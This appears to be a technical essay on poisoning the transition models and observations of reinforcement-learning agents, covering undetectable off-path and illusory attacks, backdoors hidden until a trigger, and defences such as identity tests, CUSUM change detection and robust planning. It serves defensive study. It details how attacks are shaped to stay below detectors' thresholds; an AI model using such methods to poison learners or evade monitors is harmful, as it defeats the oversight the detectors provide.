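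Against online learners, falsifying only entries off the target policy can lower the attack cost, which is why Rakhsha and colleagues introduced (P2). If the falsified entries belong to the target policy, the attacker has to keep falsifying feedback for as long as the learner follows that policy, and in their simulations the total attack cost grew in proportion to time. An off-path attacker has to falsify feedback only when the learner deviates. Its average attack cost kept falling against a learner that gradually stopped exploring, but levelled off against one that continued to explore at a low constant rate.

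Off-path poisoning has another limit when the learner knows the range of possible rewards. The attacker can't raise the target policy's apparent value, so it has to make every rival policy look worse. If route A succeeded only 5% of the time, making route B look worse by a margin of 0.1 would require a negative chance of delivery on route B. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their attacker lower rewards without limit.

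Returns below forecast are also weaker evidence of poisoning than the depot example suggests. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that the model overrates, so an inaccurate model leads to returns below forecast even if nobody has poisoned it. The learner may not notice a shortfall if it takes its rewards from the supplied model instead of measuring them in the real environment. Returns that match the forecast don't rule out a backdoor either, because a backdoor can leave returns intact until its trigger appears.

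### When the reward signal itself may be false

Off-path poisoning works even though everything the learner observes is true. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a related result for learners that may observe false rewards. In the paper's setting, a corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the learner observes. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

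Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when nothing is assumed about how the corruption works. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The learner receives the same information in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. A learner that earns 80 in true reward over 100 steps in one world therefore earns 20 in the other.

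So no policy can reduce the worst-case loss below half that of the worst policy. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but without further information it can't rule out that the cake reading is false and the shower reading is correct.

Limiting the corruption may not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the learner can move freely, and at least half of the doubtful states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Even a learner that uses Bayes' rule to maximise true reward can lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step in these environments, where n is the number of doubtful states. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

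In both settings, different worlds can produce the same record. But the robot in the shower gets false feedback, which more time there won't correct. The planner at the depot gets true feedback but has none from route B, where a few runs would help. The theorem is also about lost reward, so it doesn't directly show how often a learner could detect corruption.

### Attacks designed to be statistically undetectable

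Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, study an attacker who falsifies what a trained agent observes. The agent knows how the normal environment behaves and looks for signs of interference. Let ρ be the distribution of its histories of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under attack ν. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as far as possible subject to

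KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(ρ/ρ_ν) over histories without an attack. It limits how well any test can tell histories with an attack from those without one. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, so no test can beat guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack. The divergence is also zero in off-path poisoning, where it compares the histories that the true and poisoned models predict for the target policy.

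Their simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent has to choose the right action for the state it sees. An attacker who always swaps the states reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time. A perfect attacker swaps the rarer state every time and the other state half the time. The agent then sees both states at their usual frequencies, and its expected reward is 1/6. Staying undetectable therefore reduces the damage by a sixth.

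Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested the attacks on four standard control tasks. They gave the agents an anomaly detector trained on normal episodes and set to raise false alarms in about 3% of them. For the ε-illusory attacks, they trained an attacker with a penalty that increased whenever the divergence exceeded the limit. The perfect attacks needed no training. They showed the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, then used the environment's own transition function to compute what would have followed from there, so the agent saw a coherent episode that wasn't happening.

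The table gives the agent's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The existing attack has no limit on how detectable it can be.

| Task | No attack | Existing attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
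| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The perfect attacks could make larger changes to the observations than the other two, so comparing the columns doesn't show how much hiding alone weakens an attack. The low detection rates for the ε-illusory attacks also depend on the detector, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to its sensitivity in each task. A better detector might catch more. The perfect attacks don't depend on the detector in this way, but they require exact knowledge of the environment and symmetric starting states.

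The researchers also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate-level students watched a normal video of CartPole and Pendulum, then judged whether the system in each of 42 short clips was the same. They marked 34% of normal clips as different, compared with 32% of clips under ε-illusory attack and more than 80% under the two existing attacks. The difference between normal and illusory clips wasn't statistically significant, but ten people with no training in what to look for, watching clips of 10 or 100 frames, could easily miss a moderate difference.

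Unlike the planner, the attacked agent has a sound policy but receives false observations, so the attacker has to keep interfering at every step. An attacker who poisons a planner's model can stop interfering once the model is altered, and the learner's true observations will still match the plan.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, identify when a learner can catch an attacker who feeds it false states. Their learner has already estimated the value of each action in the genuine environment. It checks whether the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state agrees, on average, with this estimate. The check is guaranteed to detect the attack without false alarms, with probability approaching 1 as observations accumulate, only if

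Φ_min > 2(1 + g) · ε̄.

Φ_min is the smallest shift in expected value, across all states and actions, that the attacker's errors about the environment cause. ε̄ is an upper limit on the error in the learner's own value estimates. The learner therefore needs to know its environment well relative to the attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume for their perfect attacks that the attacker can reproduce the environment exactly, and such an attacker causes no shift.

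The poisoned planner starts in a worse position because its value estimates come from the false model. At the depot, the model gives "always A" a value of 70. A round on route A earns 0.7 on average and returns the learner to a state with a discounted value of 0.99 × 70 = 69.3. These add up to 70, so the check finds nothing wrong.

### What breaks the argument

The proof compares two models that agree on everything the learner does, and it assumes the learner has no other information. Prior knowledge can rule out one of the models before the learner acts. For instance, a robot's designer may know that objects don't pass through walls and reject a model in which they do. Hiding the poisoning usually requires larger changes to the alternatives to the learner's plan, which can make such contradictions more likely.

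Prior knowledge can also connect the altered entries to the ones the learner observes. Suppose the poisoned table gives route B a 40% failure rate and attributes every failure to van breakdowns. If the same van breaks down equally often on both routes, route A should fail at least 40% of the time, so a learner that sees A fail only 30% of the time has reason to question the figure for B. Physical settings such as friction create similar links between actions. But a drop in a single route's success rate from 0.9 to 0.6 violates no law of physics, and a learner without specific knowledge of that route would have no reason to doubt it.

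A second source of information helps more directly. Everitt and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other observation to check a false reading against. They propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the learner find out about a state from elsewhere, for instance through a human evaluation. If at most q states give corrupt information, the learner can recover the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states by taking a majority vote.

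By the same reasoning, three copies of a transition table would be enough if at most one were poisoned and the rest agreed. In practice, unpoisoned estimates differ slightly, so the learner would have to allow for some disagreement. The copies must also come from independent sources, because three suppliers who used the same poisoned records would make the same error.

The learner can also deviate from its plan and try route B, where the two models predict different observations. But the poisoned model predicts a loss of 0.1 for each round on route B, so a planner that trusts it expects no benefit from checking. In a larger environment, the attacker can make the rival actions appear to lead to the worst state in the model, so that the test that would reveal the poisoning also appears to be the learner's most dangerous option.

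## The view that testing the model against the world exposes it

Off-path poisoning stays hidden only while the learner follows its plan. On this view, the learner should therefore spend some time on actions its plan would never choose. It then has to decide which actions to try, how often to try them, and whether the results justify what it gives up to get them.

### Measuring how alike two models look

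Duan and colleagues start with an easier problem than the victim's, because their observer knows both candidate models. To measure how alike the models look under a given policy, they use the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

B = Σ √(Pr₁(h) · Pr₂(h)).

The sum runs over every history h of a given length, and Pr₁(h) and Pr₂(h) are the probabilities of h under the two models. The coefficient is 1 if the models give every history the same probability, and 0 if no history is possible under both.

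If the two models are equally likely at the start, the observer's chance of error lies between B²/4 and B/2, so it goes to zero if and only if B does.

At the depot, route B succeeds 60% of the time in the supplied model and 90% of the time in the true one, so one run on B gives a coefficient of √(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.935. The runs are independent, so each further run on B multiplies the coefficient by 0.935, while a run on route A leaves the coefficient unchanged.

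| Runs on route B | Coefficient | Upper limit on error (B/2) | Actual error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.935 | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 0.510 | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 0.260 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| 35 | 0.095 | 4.7% | 1.5% |

The upper limit guarantees an error of 5% or less only at 35 runs, although 20 are enough. The coefficient is still useful because it's easy to compute in larger problems, where listing every history to find the exact error would be impractical. For a policy that doesn't change over time, Duan and colleagues compute the coefficient by repeatedly multiplying a matrix with one row and one column per state.

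Their bound also covers an observer who starts with the wrong prior. Suppose the two models are equally likely, but the learner gives poisoning only a 1% chance. The bound then requires 69 runs instead of 35, but the learner's error still goes to zero as the number of runs grows.

### When detection becomes certain

Duan and colleagues call a state-action pair informative if the two models predict different next-state probabilities but share at least one possible next state. At the depot, the only such pair is taking route B. They call a pair revealing if the models share no possible next state, so a single trial shows which model is right. An informative pair can also show this in one trial if the learner happens to see a transition that only one of the models allows.

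The error goes to zero if and only if, with probability one, the policy either encounters informative pairs infinitely often or produces a transition that only one model allows (their Theorem 1).

Each visit to an informative pair reduces the coefficient by some factor, so it stays above zero after any finite number of visits. With unlimited visits, the observed frequencies converge to their true values, which only one of the models predicts correctly.

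The attacker that Rakhsha and colleagues study poisons the model but leaves a nonzero probability on everything that can really happen. No single observation can prove such a model wrong, so the learner's evidence against it is always statistical.

The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and some policies approach that limit very slowly. Suppose the learner tries route B with probability 1/n in round n, as a learner that gradually stops exploring might. It will try B infinitely often, so it is certain to detect the poisoning eventually, but the expected number of trials reaches 35 only after about 10¹⁵ rounds. If the probability falls as 1/n² instead, the learner tries B only a finite number of times, and some chance of error always remains.

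Duan and colleagues' models do not include rewards. A learner that observes its rewards can treat them as part of the next state, like the deliveries in the depot example.

### Finding a test policy, and where none exists

Given two candidate models, Duan and colleagues' algorithm either finds a policy that makes detection certain or establishes that there is none:

1. Merge the models into one in which a transition is possible if either model allows it. Redirect any transition that only one model allows to a special end state, which marks the question as settled.
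2. Find the groups of states in which the learner can stay for ever while still being able to move from any state to any other.
3. Keep the groups that contain an informative pair, as well as the special end states.
4. Find every state from which some policy is certain to reach one of these groups. If the starting state isn't among them, no policy can make detection certain.
5. Otherwise, go to one of these groups and then choose at random among the actions that keep the learner inside it.

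The algorithm runs in polynomial time. Its slowest steps take time proportional to the total number of actions times the cube of the number of states, or about 200 million basic operations for 100 states with two actions each. Once the algorithm has identified the informative pairs, the answer depends only on which transitions are possible, and their exact probabilities affect only the speed of detection.

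If a policy that doesn't change over time makes detection certain, the coefficient falls exponentially with the length of the history. A learner that takes route B in a share x of its rounds multiplies the coefficient by about 1 − 0.065x per round. It needs 35 rounds to reach the 5% guarantee if it always takes B, and about 35,000 if it takes B once every thousand rounds.

Duan and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated person walking through an 8 × 8 grid representing an urban area. A normal visitor and an intruder behave alike under passive observation. Under active surveillance, the intruder tends to leave a monitored park, while the normal visitor tends to stay. In four simulated cases, the observer's belief didn't change until the person reached the park, and then it settled on the correct type. The algorithm guarantees that the learner will find out the type, but it isn't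 designed to minimise the time this takes. Under its own policy, the observer would have chosen at random between passive observation and active surveillance, so the researchers always used active surveillance to get a faster answer.

Step 4 can fail when some moves are irreversible. Suppose the company permanently transfers the learner to another depot after one run on route B. One run leaves a 35% chance of error at even odds, and nothing the learner sees at the new depot will reduce it. In other environments, the learner may lose access to the informative pairs before it has tried any of them.

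This problem doesn't arise in the tasks that Rakhsha and colleagues' theory covers. These tasks have no dead ends, so a learner can return to any altered transition any number of times. Their attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy, but if the attack changes any transition, following some other policy would expose it.

### What the test costs at the depot

If the supplied model is correct, the learner makes 0.1 fewer deliveries on each run of route B than it would on route A, or 3.5 fewer over the 35 runs. If the model is poisoned, the learner makes 0.2 more deliveries on each run.

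Suppose the learner has 1,000 rounds left and makes the 35 runs first. If it discovers poisoning, it stays on B and gains 200 deliveries over the full period. If p is the prior probability of this particular poisoning and the test makes no errors, testing pays when

200p > 3.5(1 − p),

or when p is above about 1.7%. The actual test would miss the poisoning about 2% of the time and raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. Including those errors raises the threshold to about 2.2%.

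The result depends heavily on how long the learner will use the model. With only 100 rounds left, the error-free threshold is about 15%. The timing of the runs also matters. A learner that spreads its 35 runs evenly over 35,000 rounds loses the same 3.5 deliveries if the model is clean, but about 7,000 if it is poisoned, while it waits for the test result.

The supplied model describes the environment but contains no estimate of its own reliability, so the learner has to estimate p from other information, such as the supplier's record or the number of people who could have edited the table.

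### When the learner doesn't know the alternative

All these figures assume a true success rate of 90% on route B, which a real victim wouldn't know. If the true rate were 75%, the same bound would require 177 runs, and the learner would lose 17.7 deliveries on them if the model were clean. The poisoning would also do less harm, because the learner would lose only 0.05 deliveries a round by staying on A.

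One response is to list many possible alternatives. Duan and colleagues extend their algorithm to any number of candidate models, but its running time can grow exponentially with that number. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of actions an attacker might have altered. If there are 20 such actions, each either left alone or altered in one known way, there are about a million candidates.

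Identity testing avoids the list. The learner compares its observations with the supplied model and asks only whether the real environment differs from it by more than a chosen amount. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, solve this problem for a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random without anyone choosing actions. The tester knows the reference chain and sees one long sequence of states from an unknown chain. With high probability, it must accept if the two are identical and reject if, in some state, their next-state distributions differ by more than ε in total variation. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, a sequence of this length is enough:

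m = (1/π\*) · max{√d/ε², t_mix}

The number of states is d. The term √d/ε² is roughly the number of visits the tester needs to one state to check what follows it, so halving ε quadruples that number. In the long run, the reference chain spends a fraction π\* of its time in its rarest state, and dividing by π\* gives the number of steps until even that state has had enough visits. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps the reference chain takes to come close to its long-run behaviour from any start. It matters when the chain moves slowly between regions, because a long stay in one region provides no evidence about the others.

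The test counts the visits to each state and rejects if any count differs by more than 50% from the number the reference chain predicts. Then, for each state, it compares the states that followed each visit with the reference probabilities, and rejects if any state fails. By the Markov property, the records for a single state are independent draws, so an ordinary test for independent data is enough.

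For a learner that always takes route B at the depot, the formula gives about 39 runs with ε = 0.3, close to the earlier 35, though the omitted constants could make the real number much larger. With 100 equally common states and fast mixing, it gives about 11,000 steps at ε = 0.3 and 10 million at ε = 0.01. Learning the chain to the same accuracy replaces √d with d, which multiplies the 100-state figures by ten. Wolfer and Kontorovich prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no test could do much better on the hardest chains. A refined version of their bound is lower for chains in which each state leads to only a few others.

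The formula uses only properties of the reference chain, which is the model the learner already has. The learner can therefore work out how long the test must be before starting it, without assuming anything about the true chain beyond its set of states. It still has to choose ε, and the test may miss any alteration smaller than ε.

Later work removed the dependence on mixing time for some chains. *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) considers chains whose long-run behaviour looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, such as a random walk on a network. About 1/(ε⁴π\*) steps are enough for these chains, but ε now measures a different distance, which is based on the same square-root products as the Bhattacharyya coefficient and reflects how quickly the two chains become distinguishable as the history gets longer.

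The result also requires the two chains to spend similar shares of time in each state. The true chain's share must be within ε/2 of the reference chain's share, as a proportion of the reference share. The depot fails this condition by a wide margin, because runs on route B end in a delivery 90% of the time instead of 60%. An attacker who redirects an action to a bad state will often break the condition too, because this changes how often the learner visits that state.

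### Testing every action that matters

A fixed policy determines the action in every state, which turns an MDP into a Markov chain. A test of that chain checks only the actions the policy takes. In an environment with 100 states and two actions per state, a learner that follows the target policy checks 100 of the 200 next-state distributions, and off-path poisoning affects only the other 100.

The learner can test every state-action pair by choosing between the actions at random, but the length of the test then depends on how often it visits the rarest pair. If the 100 states are equally common and the learner takes each action half the time, the pair-by-pair version of Wolfer and Kontorovich's formula gives about 22,000 steps at ε = 0.3. If it takes the unplanned action once in a thousand visits, the test needs about 11 million steps.

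More tests also mean more false alarms. If the learner tests 100 actions separately and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a completely accurate model will fail at least one test more than 99% of the time. Each test therefore needs a stricter threshold, which requires more data.

The learner can save effort by testing only the actions that could change its plan. For each rival action, it can calculate how wrong the model would have to be for that action to become the best choice. At the depot, route B matters only if its true success rate is above 0.7. An action needs no test if it would remain inferior even with the best outcome the learner treats as possible. But the learner makes this calculation with the supplied model, so an attacker can make an action look safe to ignore by lowering the value of everything that follows it.

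### Watching for a change

A model can also become false while the learner is using it, for instance after an update with poisoned recordings. The learner then wants to detect the change soon after it happens, without raising too many false alarms in the meantime. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, present it in this form:

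W_n = max{0, W_(n−1) + log(f₁(x_n)/f₀(x_n))}

f₀(x_n) is the probability of the latest observation if the model is right, and f₁(x_n) is its probability if the suspected change has occurred. The score W starts at zero, and the learner raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average and the score keeps returning to zero. After the change, it is positive on average and the score climbs.

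On route B, with success rates of 0.6 before the change and 0.9 after it, each delivery adds 0.41 to the score and each failure subtracts 1.39. To keep false alarms to about one in 1,000 runs, the learner sets the threshold at log 1,000, or 6.9. After the change, the score rises by 0.23 a run on average, so the alarm comes after about 31 runs. In the general version of this calculation, given by Xie and colleagues, the delay for low false-alarm rates is about |log α|/D, where α is the false-alarm rate and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. No other method can detect the change substantially sooner in the worst case.

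Xie and colleagues also illustrate the trade-off with simulated data whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see in a plot. CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

CUSUM does nothing for a learner that stays on route A, because every observation there adds log 1 = 0 to the score.

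### Detectors for learning agents

Researchers have recently applied these methods to reinforcement learning, mostly to detect wear, faults and other natural changes. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) looks for changes in the sequences of states that a learner visits under an unchanged policy. This is easy in a deterministic environment, where any new state indicates a change. In a random environment, a new state may simply be an unlikely outcome, so the method has to compare whole sequences. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detection from adaptation. An alarm signals that the agents should treat past experience with caution, and a later step determines how they adapt.

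*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies CUSUM to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside it. The agent already calculates how badly its model predicts each transition. The detector reads this prediction loss every 100 frames and compares it with the average of about the last 100 readings. A fixed baseline would raise false alarms, because the loss also drifts while the agent is learning.

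In a simulated walking task, Yang doubled gravity without telling the agent. The detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames later in all three runs, and never before the change. But the change was large and affected every movement, so the agent couldn't avoid encountering it. The method also compares the model's error with its own recent past, so if a developer trained the model on poisoned data from the start, there is no unpoisoned baseline to compare with. A slow enough change might also go undetected, because the baseline would shift with it. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

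*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies faults that are completely hidden during normal operation, such as a weakened motor that a robot's current task barely uses. Like off-path poisoning, the fault leaves no trace in what the robot observes, but a later task may depend on that motor.

Their method uses a library of short test movements, each exercising one motor. It compares the robot's response with the responses that a healthy and a weakened motor would produce, and updates the probability that each motor is faulty. It then picks the movement that should most reduce the expected cost of a wrong diagnosis, relative to the cost of making that movement. The table gives the share of faults that this method and randomly chosen movements detected in six simulated robots.

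| Robot | Random test movements | Nguyen and Huynh's method |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5% | 75.0% |
| Walker2d | 30.5% | 73.5% |
| Ant | 8.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 3.5% | 16.5% |

Choosing the movements carefully made a large difference in the middle of the range, but a simpler Bayesian rule did slightly better on Walker2d and Humanoid, with 77% and 24%. Humanoid's 17 motors, compared with Swimmer's two, probably explain much of the gap between them, since each movement tests only one motor and the robot can make only a few movements. In another experiment, the method detected about 20% of faults with two test movements and 48% with four. Nguyen and Huynh also found that their method lost its advantage in recovering from faults when the faults were mild enough for noise to obscure the response.

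These rates are probably optimistic for poisoning. Nguyen and Huynh assume that at most one motor has changed, and they calibrate the method on examples of the kind of fault it has to find. An attacker can alter several actions at once, in ways the learner has never seen. The rates also cover only trials with a fault, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

### Harmless errors

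A test of whether the model is exactly right will eventually reject every model. Suppose the model gives route B a 60% success rate and the true rate is 61%. The error doesn't change the plan, but after about 44,000 runs the learner could detect it with the same 5% guarantee.

A test that accepts small errors and rejects large ones is harder to build than a test for an exact match. Wolfer and Watanabe (2023) note in *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* that distinguishing chains closer than ε/2 to the reference from those more than ε away remained an open problem even for symmetric chains, the simplest class in this line of work. A learner can still estimate the true probabilities and check whether they fall within a tolerance, but this requires learning the chain, which takes more data than testing it.

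A tolerance also lets an attacker introduce errors that stay below the limit. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, an error of one percentage point at every step cuts a policy's value by about half, so a limit that looks strict for a single transition may still allow a damaging attack. Setting the limit by the effect on the plan would be safer, with a low tolerance for errors that add up over many steps.

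False alarms can do harm because the learner may respond by discarding something useful. Yang's agent responds to an alarm by deleting most of its older experience, which helped when gravity doubled. When gravity rose by only half, an agent that kept its old data recovered to a return of about 900, while one that deleted it levelled off at about 716.

### Dangerous actions and false feedback

The calculation for the depot treats a failed delivery as a small loss. Suppose instead that a failure on route B destroys the learner's only van. Even if the true success rate is 0.9, the learner has only a 2.5% chance of completing 35 runs without a failure. The loss is also irreversible, so the learner can't return to the informative pair to collect more evidence.

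A cautious robot won't try an action that its model predicts will be destructive, so it can't tell whether the prediction is false. The learner might instead test a cheaper copy of the robot, try a slower version of the movement, or consult records from someone who has already tried the action. It would then have to establish whether the substitute behaves like the real system. The supplied model may also show a dangerous action as harmless, in which case the test itself would cause the damage.

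Testing also relies on accurate observations. Duan and colleagues assume that the learner sees every state and action correctly. In a 35-run test, an attacker who can alter the delivery reports needs to falsify only about ten or eleven of them to make 90% look like 60%. The learner's record will then match the poisoned model, and further testing will make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

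The same problem affects a learner that runs its tests inside a poisoned simulator, because the simulator produces both the predictions and the results they are checked against. The tests must run in the real environment, with sensors and records that the model's supplier can't change. Even then, the learner can test only the situations it can reach. If the model is false only when a backdoor's trigger is present, the informative pairs lie in states that the attacker controls, and the learner may not visit them until the attack begins.

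## The view that a learner should plan for the worst case

Testing requires time, accurate feedback and a safe way to try the doubtful actions. A learner that lacks any of these can plan for the least favourable model that might be true, without deciding whether its own model is false. This approach, called robust planning, comes from operations research, where the concern was ordinary estimation error rather than attackers.

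### Planning against a set of models

El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, note that an optimal plan can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which are often poorly estimated. That paper and Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) replace the single supplied model with an uncertainty set, the models that the planner treats as possibly true. Planning then becomes a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent, conventionally called "nature", picks the model in the set under which that policy earns least. The planner chooses the policy that earns most in this worst case.

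In the simplest version, each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions, and the Bellman equation gains a minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + g · min Σ P(s') · V(s') ]

The minimum is over all distributions P in the set for s and a. If the set contains every distribution within total variation d of the supplied one, the minimum comes from moving a share d of the probability from the best next states to the worst, much as the attacker does in Rakhsha and colleagues' explicit attack. Value iteration still works, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most g. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same idea to sets that cover rewards as well as transitions, and warns that finding the worst-case model on every pass can take a lot of computation.

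The guarantee depends on whether the set contains the true model. For a set built from random data, Grand-Clément (2026) states in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the policy earns at least its computed worst case with a probability no lower than the probability that the set contains the true model. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in a paper with the same title, build such a set from a history of observations. They choose a region that contains the true parameters with probability 1 − β, then find the policy with the best worst case inside it.

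Falsified records break this guarantee. If an attacker relabels 30 of 100 runs on route B as failures, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, well below the true rate of 0.9. With 10,000 records falsified in the same proportion, the interval narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61. The extra data reduces sampling error, but it also makes the planner more confident in the wrong rate. To cover poisoning, the planner has to widen the set by the amount an attacker might have altered, and it can't determine that amount from the records.

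### Letting nature choose each row separately

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case one state at a time, so it needs a set of models in which nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. This condition is called rectangularity because the set is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. In the stricter form, nature chooses the row of probabilities for each state-action pair separately. A looser form, s-rectangularity, lets the rows for different actions in the same state depend on one another but keeps different states independent.

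The looser form can change the plan. Suppose the attacker could have altered the two routes at the depot by 0.3 in total, split in any way. If the learner always takes A, the worst case is that the whole 0.3 falls on A, leaving 0.4 deliveries a round. If the learner tosses a coin each round, damage to either route affects only half the rounds on average, so the worst case is the routes' average of 0.65 minus 0.15, or 0.5. Mixing the routes equally is therefore the best worst-case plan. Grand-Clément gives a small problem in which the only optimal fixed policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

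Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément adapts a proof based on the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. Each of n towns becomes a state, and the learner has only one action. It earns 1 whenever it is in the starting town and nothing elsewhere. Nature can choose any transition probabilities along the roads, as long as the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to 1. This last rule ties the rows together and keeps the average time between visits to the starting town at n steps or less, so the learner's value can't fall below 1/(1 − gⁿ). Nature reaches this limit only if the learner always returns after exactly n steps, which requires a complete round trip. Computing the worst case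 would therefore show whether such a trip exists.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how the same obstacle affects algorithms. For non-rectangular sets, no robust Bellman update is guaranteed to bring the estimates closer to the answer on each pass. The best policy may also depend on where the learner is likely to start, which never happens in an ordinary MDP.

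Rectangularity is realistic for an attacker who can edit each row of a table up to a fixed limit, but not for one whose limit applies to the table as a whole, or one who changes gravity in a simulator and so shifts every row together. A planner can always enlarge a set with linked rows into a rectangular one, but it then guards against combinations that no attacker could produce, such as strong gravity for one movement and weak gravity for the next. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that when many rows depend on a smaller number of shared factors, enlarging the set doesn't change the worst case for any given policy.

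### What caution does at the depot

With the supplied model of the depot, the learner starts from success rates of 0.7 for route A and 0.6 for route B, and allows a separate radius of 0.3 around each. The true rate of 0.9 on route B is just inside the set, so the guarantee holds. In the worst case A succeeds 40% of the time and B 30%, so the learner takes A, as it would have with no defence.

Any equal radius gives this result, because it lowers both values by the same amount and A keeps its lead of 0.1. Experience on route A makes the problem worse. After thousands of runs, the learner knows A's success rate almost exactly and can shrink A's radius to nearly zero, but it has learned nothing about B. The worst cases are then 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so A's lead grows to 0.4.

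Worst-case planning does better against an attacker who overrates an action. Suppose the supplied model gives a third route, C, a success rate of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.6. The learner has a second source for A and none for C, so it uses a radius of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for C. The worst cases are 0.6 for A and 0.55 for C, so the learner stays on A and earns 0.7. An ordinary planner would have taken C. But worst-case planning helped here because the radii differed, so the learner had to know in advance which estimate to trust less.

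Caution can also reduce a learner's reward when nobody has altered its model. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 at every step forever from one option, while a verified alternative gives 0.6 at every step. With g = 0.99, these options are worth 100 and 60. If the learner allows for an error of one percentage point in the unverified transitions, the first option's value can fall to about 50, as in Lobel and Parr's worst case. The learner then picks the second option, and gives up 40 if the model was right.

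Grand-Clément's notes also contain an example relevant to the choice between caution and testing. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward. Either way, the learner is back at the start two steps later. There are two possible models, which differ in which action leads to the good state. The best fixed policy chooses by coin toss on every visit and has a value of 24.9 at g = 0.99. A policy that chooses by coin toss only on the first visit, observes the resulting state and then always takes the better action has a value of 49.3 under either model.

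If the set also includes every model in between, that advantage disappears, because in one of those models both actions lead to the good state half the time and the learner has nothing to discover. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the set is convex (it contains every blend of its members) and s-rectangular, some fixed policy always achieves the best possible worst case. So under these assumptions, which make robust planning easy, a planner that optimises only for the worst case gains nothing by experimenting.

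### Minimising regret

Another way to plan for the worst case is to use minimax regret. A policy's regret under a given model is the value of the best policy for that model minus the policy's own value. A minimax-regret planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. Unlike a planner that maximises worst-case value, it counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

Let the radius again be 0.3 on each route, so that A's true rate lies between 0.4 and 1.0 and B's between 0.3 and 0.9. A learner that takes A with probability x has two extremes to worry about:

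- If A is as good as possible and B as bad as possible, each run on B loses 0.7, and the average regret is 0.7(1 − x).
- If B is as good as possible and A as bad as possible, each run on A loses 0.5, and the average regret is 0.5x.

Raising x reduces one of these regrets and increases the other, so the worst-case regret is lowest where the two are equal, at x = 0.7/1.2 = 0.583. The learner then takes A in about 58% of rounds and B in the rest, and its regret can't exceed 0.292 a round. Always taking A risks a regret of 0.5 a round.

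| Plan | Share of rounds on A | Deliveries a round if B's true rate is 0.9 | Deliveries a round if the model is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Worst case, radius 0.3 on each route | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Worst case, 0.3 shared between the routes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Smallest maximum regret, radius 0.3 on each route | 0.583 | 0.783 | 0.658 |

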